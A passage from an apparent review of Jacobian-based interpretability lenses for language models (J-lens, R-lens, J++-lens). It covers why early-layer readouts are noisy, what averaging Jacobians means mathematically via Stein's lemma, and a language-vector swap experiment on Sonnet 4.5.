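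Attention is another possible source of variation between contexts. In one variant, Gurnee and colleagues froze the attention weights in the backward pass, so gradients passed through attention only along the value path. The lens worked about as well, and removing its vectors sometimes had a larger effect on the output. Changes in where a head attends depend on which other tokens are present, so the contributions of these changes may largely cancel in the average and leave mainly noise.

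### Why early layers are unreadable

In roughly the first third of the layers, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues considered two explanations: the lens fails there, or early activations contain nothing that a linear method could decode into relevant words.

*R-Lens*, a blog post from August 2026, shows that the lens itself causes at least part of the problem. Like the J-lens, the R-lens averages over texts, but it freezes normalisation factors and activation gates in the backward pass, much as relevance patching does. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens didn't show it until layer 14. At the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens never showed it.

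The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models tested and the largest advantage in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. In nearly all models, removing the R-lens vectors for intermediate concepts reduced accuracy on 30 two-step questions more than removing the J-lens vectors did. The early layers of these models therefore contain relevant, decodable information.

Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests why true derivatives work poorly there. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country's activation as the proportions changed, then switched sharply to the other's. A Jacobian that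 starts before this transition includes the sharp switch, so it should be small for most inputs and very large for a few. This could plausibly explain the noisy averages, although the researchers did not test it.

A smaller study of the Italian model Minerva-7B fits the same pattern. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for answers that the model represented internally but did not give. In early layers, the J-lens found six cases that the logit lens missed, and the logit lens found four that the J-lens missed, which looks like noise. In later layers, the J-lens found four extra cases and missed none that the logit lens found. This is weak evidence for the J-lens, because if the two lenses were equally good, all four disagreements would favour the same lens one time in eight.

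Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, which combines frozen coefficients with more selective averaging. It sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each, and takes a weighted sum of the eight averages. The weights are fitted on tasks whose intermediate steps are known, and clusters with incoherent readouts get small or negative ones. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the lens to decode how fine-tuning had changed a model's weights, aiming to expose hidden behaviours. It ranked the word they were looking for higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings. The plain J-lens rarely improved the ranking when all layers were combined, because it promoted the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

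### What an average of different matrices means

For a fixed small step s, J̄s is exactly the average of the first-order effects of s in all the contexts, however much the individual Jacobians differ. But the average effect can be unlike the effect in any one context.

Suppose a direction raises a logit by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so it is a null direction of the averaged Jacobian, even though it changes the logit in every context. The "quiet" directions of Noroozi and colleagues could still affect individual outputs in this way. Averaging JᵀJ instead avoids the cancellation, because squared effects can't be negative, but it discards the sign of each effect.

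Averaging can also change the singular values. The matrices diag(3, 1) and diag(1, 3) each have a clear leading direction, but their average, diag(2, 2), has none. Ostrow and colleagues generalize this example to Jacobians that all have the same steeply falling singular values but whose average has equal singular values.

They also compared averaged and individual Jacobians in four language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they computed 768 Jacobians from the middle layer to the last, on texts ranging from poems to Python code. In a two-dimensional plot of the 100 largest singular values, the average lay apart from the individual matrices. It also appeared separate in plots of the singular vectors.

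These plots may exaggerate how much the J-lens's average differs from individual Jacobians. Ostrow and colleagues computed only effects on the next position, which travel through attention. The J-lens also includes each position's effect on itself, to which the residual connection adds the same identity matrix in every context. The average should therefore be closer to individual Jacobians where this shared part dominates, as it tends to in late layers.

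### The average slope and the best linear fit

Yan and colleagues propose instead that the averaged Jacobian approximates the best linear map from activations to the average of the model's present and future final vectors. Their argument relies on Stein's lemma, which connects average slopes to least-squares fits.

In one dimension, let x have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and call its density p. Then p′(x) = −x p(x), and integration by parts gives

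mean of f′(x) = ∫ f′p dx = −∫ fp′ dx = ∫ x f p dx = mean of x f(x).

The last expression is the slope of the least-squares line through f, because x has mean 0 and variance 1. For f(x) = x³, for example, the slope is 3x², which averages 3, and the least-squares slope is the mean of x⁴, also 3. For vectors with a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the corresponding result is

mean of J = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹,

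which is the matrix that linear regression would find.

If x is instead always 1 or −1, the slope of x³ is 3 at both points, but the line through them has slope 1, so the average slope is too high. When activations lie on plateaus, the average slope is too low. At the toy model's two natural states, the average slope is 0.012, while the best-fitting line has slope 1.

The lemma also fails for functions with jumps. A function that steps from 0 to 1 at x = 0 has zero slope everywhere else, so its average slope is zero, but its least-squares slope is about 0.4. Averaging Jacobians therefore can't recover the effect of switching experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

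Yan and colleagues separate two errors. The first comes from curvature and remains even with the best linear map. The second is the difference between that map and the averaged Jacobian, and it vanishes when the activations are Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were larger for earlier layers, and the paper offers this as an explanation for unreadable early readouts. It adds the squares of the two errors to get a total, but the first is an error in the output and the second is an error in a matrix of slopes. The sum has a clear meaning only if the activations are scaled to have unit variance in every direction.

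Ostrow and colleagues object that Transformer activations are far from Gaussian, partly because of massive activations. The second error term in Yan and colleagues' formula accounts for this, so the objection applies only to treating the J-lens as close to an optimal fit.

Even if activations were Gaussian, another problem would remain, because the final vectors depend on the other tokens as well as on h. Suppose the output is h + c, where c comes from another token and always equals h. The Jacobian with respect to h is 1, but regressing the output on h gives a slope of 2, because the slope also includes the effect of c. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this dependence when they use Stein's lemma to motivate a lens for words that span several tokens. This dependence also supports the review's explanation of why the J-lens and the tuned lens behave differently.

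### Large, steady and consistent effects

Ostrow and colleagues explain the lens without assuming a distribution. For a unit direction v, they write the length of the averaged effect as a product of three factors:

‖J̄v‖ = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence.

Magnitude is the average length of the effect over all contexts and distances between tokens. Lag coherence is the fraction of that length that remains after averaging the effect over distances within a context, and it is low if the effect changes direction from one token to the next. Context coherence is the fraction of the remaining length that is left after also averaging over contexts.

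Suppose one direction moves the output by 10 in 55% of contexts and by −10 in the other 45%. Its average effect is 1. A direction that moves the output by 2 in every context ranks above it, although its effect in each context is five times smaller.

The product is an identity that holds for any collection of matrices. It explains what kind of direction gets a large singular value after averaging, but doesn't show that language models have many such directions. These directions can matter while accounting for little of the variance in activations, because none of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along v. Gurnee and colleagues found that combinations of up to about 25 J-lens vectors never explained more than 10% of the activation variance beyond what random vectors did.

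The J-lens vector for a token is J̄ᵀw, where w is the token's row of W_U, so it is a weighted mixture of J̄'s singular vectors. A small change in J̄ changes J̄ᵀw only slightly, so claims about a J-lens vector don't require a spectral gap, unlike claims about J̄'s leading singular vector.

To test the three factors, Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers on sequences generated by three hidden variables. Each variable moved around a ring of states and appeared in the tokens only some of the time, so the model had to track it. For this task, they could calculate the optimal predictor and its averaged Jacobian exactly.

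Each experiment varied one factor. Making a variable persist longer increases its magnitude, and making it rotate faster around the ring lowers its lag coherence. To lower context coherence, the researchers added a key that sometimes reversed the meaning of the next observation.

The averaged Jacobian ranked the variables in the predicted order for persistence in every training run. For rotation, it did so in every run at the first layer tested and in all but one run at the second. The ranking also followed the theory with the keys, but the results were noisier. There, the Transformer responded to the least consistent variable far more consistently than the optimal predictor did. The theory also predicted how persistent a steady variable must be to overtake a rotating one, with an error of up to about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

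Ostrow and colleagues studied the factors only in these toy models. Measuring them in a language model would show whether a low-ranked direction has little effect anywhere or has large effects that cancel out. The averaged Jacobian alone can't distinguish these two cases.

### The same readout with different effects

Averaging reduces the influence of quirks in individual prompts, and for J-lens vectors it evidently leaves enough signal to find directions that work across many prompts. But the averaged Jacobian no longer describes the model's response to a particular input. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows how much this loss can matter.

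The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, none of which named its own language, and set the model several tasks on them. The language's name appeared in the J-lens readouts about equally often across the tasks. The researchers then replaced that language's J-lens vector with another's, such as Spanish with French. When asked to name the language, the model changed its answer on essentially every trial. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

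The averaged Jacobian is the same matrix in every task, so it can't predict that the swap will change one answer and not another. A Jacobian computed on the actual prompt might detect the difference, but it would still be reliable only for small steps. The swap itself is better evidence for a claim about why the model gave a particular answer, because it measures the effect of a finite change in the context the claim is about.
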